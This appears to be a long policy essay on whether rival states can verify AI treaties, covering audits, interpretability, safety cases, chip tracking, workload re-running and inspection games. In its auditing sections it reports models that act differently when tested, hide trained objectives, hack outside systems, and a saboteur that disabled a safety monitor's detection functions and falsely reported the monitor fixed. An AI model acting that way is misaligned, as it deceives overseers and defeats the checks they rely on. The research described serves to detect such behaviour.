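Researchers at Anthropic measured how realistic automated audits are by having a language model judge which of two transcripts came from an audit and which from real use. In scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on its task, the judge mistook the audit for real use only 4.6% of the time, compared with about 50% if it couldn't tell them apart at all. Giving the auditing agent real instructions, tools and code raised this to 32.8%. In very high-stakes scenarios, which would matter most for a treaty, the task itself tended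 to give the audit away. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that some models can also distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Unrepresentative tests can make a model look worse than it is. Red-teamers pick hard requests on purpose, so a model may fail more often in their tests than in ordinary use. Red-teaming is therefore a sensible way to look for faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they will occur.

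### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to try to work out how it produces its answers. In principle this could get around the sampling problem, because someone who understood the mechanism behind a behaviour could predict what the model would do in untested situations. But Fujimoto and Benz observe that the methods aren't yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

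For now, interpretability is more useful for finding leads. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be sceptical of AI regulation and not to admit it. An automated investigator that could only chat with the model identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can label, it succeeded in 8. The tool picked up features about regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. However, the investigator succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two tools that did not use the model's internal activity.

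The same tool also produced an unhelpful lead on a model trained to cheat at programming problems by writing in the expected answers. It picked up features about competitive programming, and the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. So an investigator who finds nothing suspicious inside a model can't rule out that the evidence is there.

### What a proof can cover

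A mathematical proof seems ideal for rivals, because one side can check it without trusting the side that wrote it. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an OpenAI model solved, with proofs that anyone can download and check in minutes. Taylor, who runs an AI company and helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, argues that verification works in mathematics but lags in fields such as biotechnology and defence.

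Programmers can prove things about ordinary software too. For a program that sorts lists, they can prove the theorem that, for every possible list, the output contains the same items in the right order. The program's rules are written down, "in the right order" has an exact meaning, and nothing outside the computer affects whether the theorem is true.

A neural network is also a program, and someone could prove that it multiplies and adds its numbers correctly. That would reveal almost nothing about how it behaves, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training has set, not on rules that a programmer wrote. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of proving that a language model will always start a sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input. Even this belongs to a class of problems, called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.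 (The result is about the worst case. Particular networks may be easier, and researchers have proved some properties of small ones.)

AI may make it much easier to find proofs, but somebody still has to state the theorem. Nobody has an exact definition of "does not help anyone build a weapon", an example of what Wallin and Reddie call the specification problem. The same paragraph of chemistry might help a farmer or a bomber, depending on who reads it and what they already have. So the theorem would have to include a mathematical description of the world outside the computer, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description.

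Proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around a model. An engineer might prove that a payment system never sends money without a valid approval code, whatever the model outputs. The engineer wouldn't need to understand the model to do this. But the proof wouldn't stop the model from persuading an employee to approve a bad payment, or from breaking in through a part of the system the proof didn't cover. The second danger is real, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all hacked outside systems during tests in 2026, as Taylor recounts.

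### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe. MIRI notes that airlines, oil and gas companies and makers of medical devices commonly have to provide one. A safety case can combine test results with evidence about training, monitoring and security. It shows reviewers which claims the conclusion most depends on, but it doesn't make weak evidence stronger.

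Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, considered eight ways in which the model might help bring about a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. It argued that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own, that an assessment had found no evidence of any, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It added that the model's limited abilities and Anthropic's safeguards would together make ambitious harm very difficult.

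METR agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It was less sure that the model couldn't hide its goals, because the assessment had missed some milder misbehaviour and might have missed more. METR also said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

That last piece of evidence doesn't exist until a model is released, so a government can't use it to decide whether to allow the release, and a rival can't use it to assess a model that stays secret.

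The review also relied on Anthropic's cooperation. The company answered more than two dozen questions, and METR dropped or softened some of its objections as a result. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic manual check of whether those tasks looked more worrying than the rest. A foreign inspector might not get such frank answers, or might not believe them.

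Even a cooperative company can fail to show that its AI is safe. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research and development, and found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion may still have been correct, but a rival government would have good reason to assume the worst about the gaps in the report.

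### Searching for a planted objective

The best way to test whether auditors would notice a dangerous model is to give them one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring systems that stand in for human approval during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had trained it to do.

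Three of the teams could examine the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

With only one model and four teams, this result could have been due to luck or differences in skill. Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. Single agents equipped with chat, interpretability and data analysis tools solved it 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it 42% of the time. Interpretability and a tool for searching the training data were key to solving it, which fits the human result. However, the researchers had also used this challenge while developing the agents, which may have inflated the scores. In December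 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of the model so that others could try their own methods on it.

*AuditBench*, one of the 2026 follow-ups, gave mixed results. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, ranging from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An automated investigator made ten guesses about each model, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which generated many pieces of raw text for the model to continue outside its usual chat format, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best tool. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from examples and then had further training that penalised confessions.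 On these, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

Auditors may still need to see inside a model despite these results. The best tools in *AuditBench* required more control over how text enters the model than an ordinary chat window provides, and none of the tools could search the training data, which had been so useful before. The investigator was also a fairly small model that often used its tools badly, and a team of human experts might have got more out of the same access. But the researchers warn that planted behaviours like these may be easier to find than ones that emerge during normal training.

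Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a shortened version of Anthropic's pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When one saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed. A human auditor, working from about 2,100 automated test conversations, classified all five models correctly within two hours.

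On its own, the automated agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The result is only a minimum standard for auditing, because the researchers hadn't trained any of the saboteurs to hide from auditors.

These experiments suggest that a Verifier should ask for the weights, the training data and permission to run the model in unusual ways. This is much more sensitive than a visit to a missile factory. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) notes that INF inspectors could do their job without seeming to threaten other state secrets. They also had no way to take a missile with them, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. The transparency-security trade-off is therefore worst for the access that auditors find most useful.

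Some developers give even friendly governments less access than others do. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026).

### Who would do the checking?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, an outside auditor, began to receive "employee-like access" at the company in October 2026. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, it would let outsiders see the evidence and have them publish their conclusions.

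In an early test of this approach, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. That may be enough for a government that trusts METR, but a rival government would want its own inspectors, or at least a say in choosing them.

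This was still an improvement on earlier arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that this falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, complains that claims about AI safety still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have chosen.

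In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Krywko reported that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is no better than giving them none, because they most need access to people. But he also worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

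There are also too few auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. A Massachusetts bill would require an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months and yearly audits of whether companies were following their own safety practices. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there aren't enough qualified people for a regime that demanding. The METR team at Anthropic has six members. An inspectorate that both Washington and Beijing trusted would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, and each government would probably object to many of the other's candidates.

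### Aircraft, drugs and rivals

Regulators in other fields don't wait for certainty either. They approve drugs that turn out to have unexpected side effects. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could test that directly, because by the arithmetic above it would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail, and calculate how likely a part and its back-ups are to fail together. If this is good enough for aircraft, why should AI have to meet a higher standard?

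Stanovsky and colleagues argue that successful regulation depends on a theory of cause and effect. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because a slower crash exerts less force. When a car or a drug causes harm, scientists can revise the theory and regulators can revise the tests. They argue that deep learning has no such theory, so a regulator cannot be certain from a good test result how a system will handle the next request.

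Showing that something is safe does not always require knowing how it works. Doctors have used some drugs for decades without knowing exactly how they work. A trial can still provide good evidence about such a drug, because its patients resemble the people who will take it later, and human bodies stay much the same from year to year. AI tests usually do not resemble later use in this way, because people can use a model for a new purpose overnight and developers replace models every few months.

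Even so, the comparison with aircraft and drugs is a good argument that a government can regulate a model at home before proving it safe. A government can order companies to report accidents, demand their data and take a product off the market. Those powers let it correct some of the mistakes that its tests miss. Stanovsky and colleagues don't conclude that regulation should wait. They propose keeping a human in charge wherever a malfunction would be too dangerous, however well the model does in tests, and putting warning labels on the rest.

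Rival states have fewer ways to correct each other's mistakes. In 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft before the United States did. It could act on its own because the crashes were public and the planes were flying in its airspace. If a model misbehaves inside a foreign military laboratory, other governments may never find out, and even if they did, they couldn't order the laboratory to switch it off. Learning from accidents also works only if the first one is survivable. The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants before regulators tightened their rules, and the AI failures that worry governments most could be far worse.

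Rivals could still share evidence that a model is dangerous. If a model produces a working weapon design in a test, experts from another country can repeat the test on the same model and get a similar result, without having to trust the people who ran it first. No number of clean tests would be as convincing as evidence that a model is safe. Step 3 is right that nobody can verify a model's safety to a rival's satisfaction, but two governments could agree to ban any model that failed a particular test without agreeing that the models that passed were safe.

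## What can be verified without knowing whether a model is safe?

Step 2 of the argument is that the important limits are those on what AI systems can do and how they will behave. If a limit on computing power prevented most of the danger, step 2 would be wrong. The weakness of AI testing would then matter much less, because rivals would only have to check how much computing each was doing, and what kind.

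Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The Verifier has to confirm that a country's chips are doing the work it declared, and has to rule out undeclared work, both in data centres that inspectors know about and in hidden ones. Confirming the declared work is of little use if the country has a hidden data centre.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could visit a country's data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This needs no new technology, so it could start as soon as governments agreed to let foreign inspectors in. A chip count also reveals much less than an audit of a model's weights and training data.

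Inspectors also need to know how many chips there should be. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory, since the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. But the count has to be very accurate. Suppose factories have shipped a million advanced chips to a country and inspectors can find 97% of them. The missing 30,000 could be enough for several secret projects, because near-frontier development takes only thousands of chips.

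Satellites are less useful for verifying AI development than they were for SALT I, when each superpower could count the other's missile silos from space. Harack and colleagues think that satellite images and spying can reveal a country's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in computing and power supply, but not what its computers are calculating. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Even for finding computing power, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at making many small sites work together as one large one.

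A chip could also report its own location, which is one form of attestation (a signed statement that a device makes about itself). Servers around the world would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be within 1,500 km. Replies to several servers would narrow down the area. The Verifier would learn roughly where the chip was without visiting it or seeing what else was in the building. The method works only if the key stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

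### Working out what the chips are doing

Chips use more electricity when they work harder, so a power meter gives a rough estimate of how much computing a data centre has done. The Verifier can compare this estimate with the work the Prover has declared. If the meters suggest 100 units of work and the declared jobs add up to 96, the four-unit gap may be ordinary inefficiency or undeclared work. Baker and colleagues say that predicting how much work a given amount of power should produce is still an open research problem.

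It's harder to tell from a power meter what kind of work the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably detect training this way if a well-resourced state tried to hide it. They think it might become feasible if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn what power readings honest work produces.

Network traffic is more informative, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates. For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, one complete set of updates is about two terabytes, while a page of text sent to a user is a few thousand bytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore like the idea of limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group can still answer users' questions, but it can't efficiently join a large training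 run.

Limiting communication with slow cables would probably require only small changes to existing technology and physical access to the site. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. Because slow cables don't collect information, they might also avoid Daley's feedback loop, in which better monitors make governments more secretive. The main uncertainty is how much communication large training runs will need in future, since researchers keep finding ways to reduce it.

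A network tap is a device that records what passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap would compute hashes of the data. The Verifier could later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, which would go to a secure facility for checking. The Prover couldn't substitute different data, because the hash wouldn't match.

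The most detailed evidence would come from the chips themselves. Some already have secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved software, and Confidential Computing, which seals off a program so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips with features like these could keep a log of their own activity. They think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but it also has some of the worst security problems. A government would have to trust chips that a rival's companies may have designed or made, and countries might have to replace many of the chips they already own. By contrast, engineers can attach some versions of taps and meters to existing machines.

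Any of these devices could be abused. A chip that reports on its owner may also let an outsider switch it off, and a monitoring agency with access to every data centre would be very powerful. Baker and colleagues would restrict monitoring to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Meters and taps can't fully establish that a declared job is the one the chips really did. The Verifier can check that by doing some of the work again:

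1. The Prover declares each job, including the code, data and model it used.
2. Taps or chips record hashes of the inputs and outputs while the work is going on.
3. The Verifier picks segments of the work at random afterwards.
4. The Prover sends the data for those segments to a secure computer, which runs them again.
5. The computer reports whether the results match.

Suppose the Verifier re-runs a fraction *q* of all segments and a violation takes up *v* of them. The chance of missing the violation completely is

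(1 − *q*)ᵛ

If the Verifier re-runs 0.1% of the segments and the violation is spread over 3,000, the chance that it re-runs none of those 3,000 is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so it catches the violation about 95% of the time.

Suppose a country declares 10,000 chips, and each segment of work takes 100 of them an hour. In 90 days the chips complete 216,000 segments, so a violation of 3,000 segments is 1.4% of the total. Re-running 0.1% of the work would keep about ten chips busy and have a 95% chance of catching that violation. The same inspection would have a 26% chance of catching a violation of 300 segments, which would involve a tenth as much computing. If a violation that small were still worrying, the Verifier could re-run 1% of the work to raise the chance to 95%.

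The same arithmetic that made safety testing look so weak helps inspectors here, because an inspector with complete records can draw a random sample of the work that the chips have already done. Safety testers can't do this with the requests that a model will get after release.

The 95% applies only to declared chips, however. Re-running can't reveal a hidden data centre, and a country that had one would presumably cheat there. The overall chance of detection therefore depends on the weakest part of the inspection, so a high figure for declared chips can be misleading.

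False alarms could be a problem too. If honest work failed to match 1% of the time, the roughly 216 re-runs in the 90-day inspection above would give an honest country an 89% chance of at least one false alarm. Mismatches can happen because chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that re-runs of language models matched the originals bit for bit, as long as the checker had the right information about the original set-up and the software avoided certain operations. The chips didn't have to be identical, because software could imitate the arithmetic of one NVIDIA chip on another. This result covers inference (running a finished model), not training.

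The two sides also have to settle who owns the secure computer. The Prover won't want to send its model to a machine that the Verifier controls, and the Verifier has no reason to trust results from a machine that the Prover controls. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run calculations without revealing the data. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) suggests instead using two sets of machines, one that the Prover trusts and one that the Verifier trusts, and comparing the results. Neither side then has to trust the other's machine to give the right answer, but the Prover still needs to be sure that its secrets won't leak from the Verifier's machine.

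In principle, cryptography could remove this problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data they used. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that governance researchers consider such proofs promising for AI but impractical at the scale of the largest models. They also point out that existing rules based on training compute rely on developers' own reports, because no technical method for verifying training exists yet.

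### Whistleblowers and AI inspectors

Building a large AI model takes many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues rank whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work among the strongest ways to verify a treaty. Governments could start using these methods with little preparation, and the methods could expose both hidden data centres and false declarations. The United Nations also recommends protecting whistleblowers, along with audits, hardware checks and software records that are hard to falsify.

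It is unclear how well this would work, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87% if 200 people know, but only 18% if 20 do. Each person's chance would be lower in a country that punishes informants' families. The chances also wouldn't be independent, since a government would choose its most loyal staff for a secret project. And as AI does more of the work in AI research, fewer people will need to know.

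AI could also do some of the inspecting. Scher and Thiergart imagine an AI system, trusted by both countries, that could examine a secret model and report only whether the model met an agreed condition, so the Verifier would never see the model. But both governments could rely on this inspector only if they were confident about how it would behave, and according to step 3, nobody can verify that.

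The two governments could reduce this difficulty by choosing a simple, well-studied model as the inspector and testing it together. Because it would do only one job, in surroundings they controlled, they would need to know much less about it than about a publicly released model. But a model that simple might not be able to understand the most advanced AI work. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the idea depends on favourable developments in AI. They also discuss designing AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the models of the time, given a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

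### How ready is the technology?

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, any of which could be enough by itself if fully developed. The six are security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They base this conclusion on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on a working system. They expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers depend on people and are less independent than they look, because a small and loyal team could defeat all of them at once.

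Harack and colleagues rated different kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
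| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They report, correctly, that states could verify many AI agreements today. But the agreements with a "yes" in the first column are about sharing things, and none of them limits what a rival can build. The argument for waiting is about agreements that set such limits.

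The "yes" for data centres in five years is more encouraging because Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of computing could do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. Their plan calls for special monitoring hardware in data centres and the shared data centre for confidential checks. Weapons remain difficult to verify because they move around and armies don't want anyone looking inside them.

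Scher and Thiergart were also hopeful in 2024, but warned that most of the methods needed years of research. They observed that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, a government that doesn't trust a chip's report of its location can send someone to look at the chip. But relying more on visits worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, so better technology might make a treaty easier to accept and to check.

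In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary. They say the methods vary in maturity and need further research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. They also examine how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that can be checked.

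Engineers have started to build prototypes. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is working on a system that uses network taps and re-running on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, and is developing methods for analysing power use and showing that a machine's memory is empty. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team controls the test plan there and publishes its results, including the failures. This matters because the companies building these systems have an interest in saying that they work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both projects but gives no detection or false alarm rates, which are the figures a government would most need. The prototypes also cover only a few racks, far fewer chips than the many thousands in a large data centre.

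Few people work on any of this. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described "a small group of engineers". *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), a report by the workshop's co-host, says that over 100 researchers and engineers attended the May event on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems, though the programme covered much more than treaties. Money could change this quickly, and IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a US consortium of government and industry to build and test the technology. There may also be commercial reasons to pay for it. Baker and colleagues note that the United States blocks sales of advanced chips to whole countries, and that American companies could sell more chips if they could verify what buyers were doing.

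### Inference first, or training too?

People who work on verification disagree about what to build first. Inference-only verification would confirm that chips were only running permitted models and not training new ones. Training verification would let some training continue and check that it stayed within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing down AI, proposes starting with inference and moving on to training later.

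Inference is probably an easier place to begin than training. The Verifier has a list of permitted models and can re-run a single answer on a few chips, and Cankaya's results suggest that the re-run can match the original exactly. A training run can use thousands of chips for months, and it changes the very model that the Verifier is trying to check.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into verifying inference, though he doesn't oppose work on it. A good political reason to share that worry is that if inspectors can verify only inference, the main limit they can support is a complete pause on training. A government that would accept slower training but not a pause would then have no agreement it was willing to sign.

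Inference-only verification also checks only which model is running, not what it is being used for. This gap is becoming more important because developers use permitted models to do AI research. A country could follow the rule strictly and still use the pause to design its next model.

Even so, a government that wants a pause soon may have to choose between inference verification and no AI computing at all. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a survey of the field by David (in Somerville), a non-expert, points out that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Once ready, verification tools would let countries turn the data centres back on. This makes the "until" in step 4 look less convincing. States could in principle verify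 a very crude limit before the technology is ready, but they would have to give up much more.

### A limit that weakens every year

A compute limit can stop working even if everyone complies, because developers find ways to get the same results with less compute. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run just under the limit would achieve after two years what originally took nine times as much compute. To keep the same capability out of reach, a treaty that began with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four.

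Lower limits are harder to check. Suppose a training run at the original limit took 10,000 chips for 100 days. After one year, training an equally capable model in the same time would take about 3,300 chips. A rule requiring countries to declare sites with more than 5,000 chips would no longer cover it. After four years, it would take about 120 chips. Chips also improve, so the actual numbers would be lower.

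But a fixed compute limit can still slow developers down, even as it becomes outdated. If they would otherwise have quadrupled their computing every year, two years without a limit would give them the equivalent of 144 times as much computing, with a factor of 16 from extra chips and a factor of nine from efficiency. With the limit, they would gain only the factor of nine. So a fixed limit might be a reasonable way to delay a dangerous capability, but it can't prevent it permanently.

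A limit on training also leaves out the computing used to run a finished model, known as inference. A model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer or makes many attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the growing use of inference could profoundly affect AI governance, in ways that depend on where it happens. Developers may use inference inside the laboratory in a more complex training programme, for example to generate solutions for a model's successor to learn from. A treaty could count that computing as training if its drafters anticipated it. If customers use the extra computing after release, a model's abilities depend partly on how much those customers are willing to spend, which a training limit doesn't restrict.

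Recent evidence suggests that tripling may be too slow. In November 2026 OpenAI published, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its base models predict unseen samples of its own code. Pretraining loss measures the errors in these predictions, so a lower loss means better predictions. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

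A seven times faster fall in loss doesn't mean that efficiency is growing seven times faster. The record also covers only one company, and some of the improvement may have come from extra computing that a treaty would have prevented. But standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used to train a model, would suggest that the fall in loss should slow down. Better training methods plausibly explain at least part of the difference. If so, a compute limit that negotiators had agreed in 2025 to lower in line with past trends would already be too high.

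OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the same data by suggesting limits on the loss itself, expressed as perplexity, the number of equally likely options a model is in effect choosing between. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people became better at understanding and monitoring AI. More efficient training wouldn't weaken such a limit.

It has other weaknesses, some of which Pachocki pointed out. Perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability and doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer other proposals, partly because developers could game the measure. An inspector would also need to run the model, or trust someone who had, whereas counting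 chips requires no access to the model.

Another option is to limit how developers divide up their computing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips would need this, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on computing that nobody was watching. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that, during a slowdown, would cut the share of its computing used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%, and use 51% to serve customers.

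Dean and Larsen don't think basic reporting would be robust enough, but argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. Nobody has yet shown this in practice. The scheme also requires someone to decide which research makes AI more capable and which makes it safer, and many experiments do both. Inspectors could verify how many hours the chips spent on an experiment and still disagree about whether to count it as capabilities or safety research.

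### What rivals could check, and when

Claims about hardware are the closest to being verifiable now. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres as soon as governments let them in, but they couldn't yet be confident of finding every hidden chip. It will probably take a few years of serious work before they can verify what the declared chips are doing.

Claims about which model is running could become verifiable on a similar timescale, probably for inference before training. This would also help verify claims about capability, because inspectors who knew they had the right model could run an agreed test on it in a sealed environment without either side seeing the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this to arrive soon, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough to withstand attacks by a powerful state. With such a test, both governments could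 accept that a model had scored 40%, and a treaty could use that score as its limit, but they couldn't be sure that the model was incapable of doing better.

We are not close to being able to reliably verify how a model will behave in new situations, and better chips or network taps won't change that. Step 2 is therefore right about any treaty that tries to separate safe models from dangerous ones, but wrong about a treaty that slows or pauses all large-scale development, because inspectors don't need to know which models are dangerous to check whether anyone is training large ones.

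## Can threats deter dangerous AI use when violations are hard to detect?

Step 5 of the argument is that, while verification lags, states can't tie their threats reliably to violations, so deterrence of dangerous AI use may have no stable equilibrium. That last phrase could mean any of four things:

1. No equilibrium exists in fixed strategies. Whatever one side always does, the other can exploit, so both have to be unpredictable.
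2. An equilibrium exists, but it includes regular violations.
3. In a crisis, each side does better by striking first than by waiting.
4. An equilibrium exists now, but technical change will erode it.

The first, literal reading of step 5 sounds the most alarming but matters least, because it is nearly always false. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no equilibrium in fixed strategies, but it has one in which both players choose at random. Whether step 5 is true on the other three readings depends on numbers such as how often a monitor misses violations and how much a player could gain by cheating.

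### Inspecting at random

Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the arms control debates of the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). In an inspection game, an inspector wants to deter another party from breaking a rule and to catch any violation quickly if deterrence fails. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) treats ticket checks on public transport and the verification of arms control treaties as examples of the same problem.

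Suppose a treaty forbids some kind of AI work. In each round a rival decides whether to violate the treaty, and an inspector decides whether to look. The numbers here are purely illustrative. The rival gets 0 for complying, 4 for a violation that escapes detection and −6 for one that the inspector catches. Each inspection costs the inspector 1. The inspector loses a further 10 from a missed violation, or 2 from one caught in time. If an inspection always detects a violation, the payoffs are:

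| | Rival complies | Rival violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | Inspector −1, rival 0 | Inspector −3, rival −6 |
| **Don't inspect** | Inspector 0, rival 0 | Inspector −10, rival 4 |

No pair of fixed strategies is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the rival complies, and the inspector can then save 1 by not inspecting, as the tram company could once all its passengers bought tickets. But if the inspector never inspects, the rival violates, and the inspector should start inspecting again.

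In the equilibrium, each side randomizes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Let *q* be the chance of an inspection and *d* the chance that an inspection detects a violation. The rival's average payoff is 4 − 10*qd* from violating and 0 from complying, so the two are equal when *qd* = 0.4. Let *p* be the chance that the rival violates. An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 but prevents a loss of 8 if it catches a violation, so it breaks even when 8*dp* = 1.

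| Chance that an inspection detects a violation | Rival violates | Inspector inspects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% of the time | 40% of the time |
| 50% | 25% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Below 40% | Always | Always, unless detection is below 12.5% |

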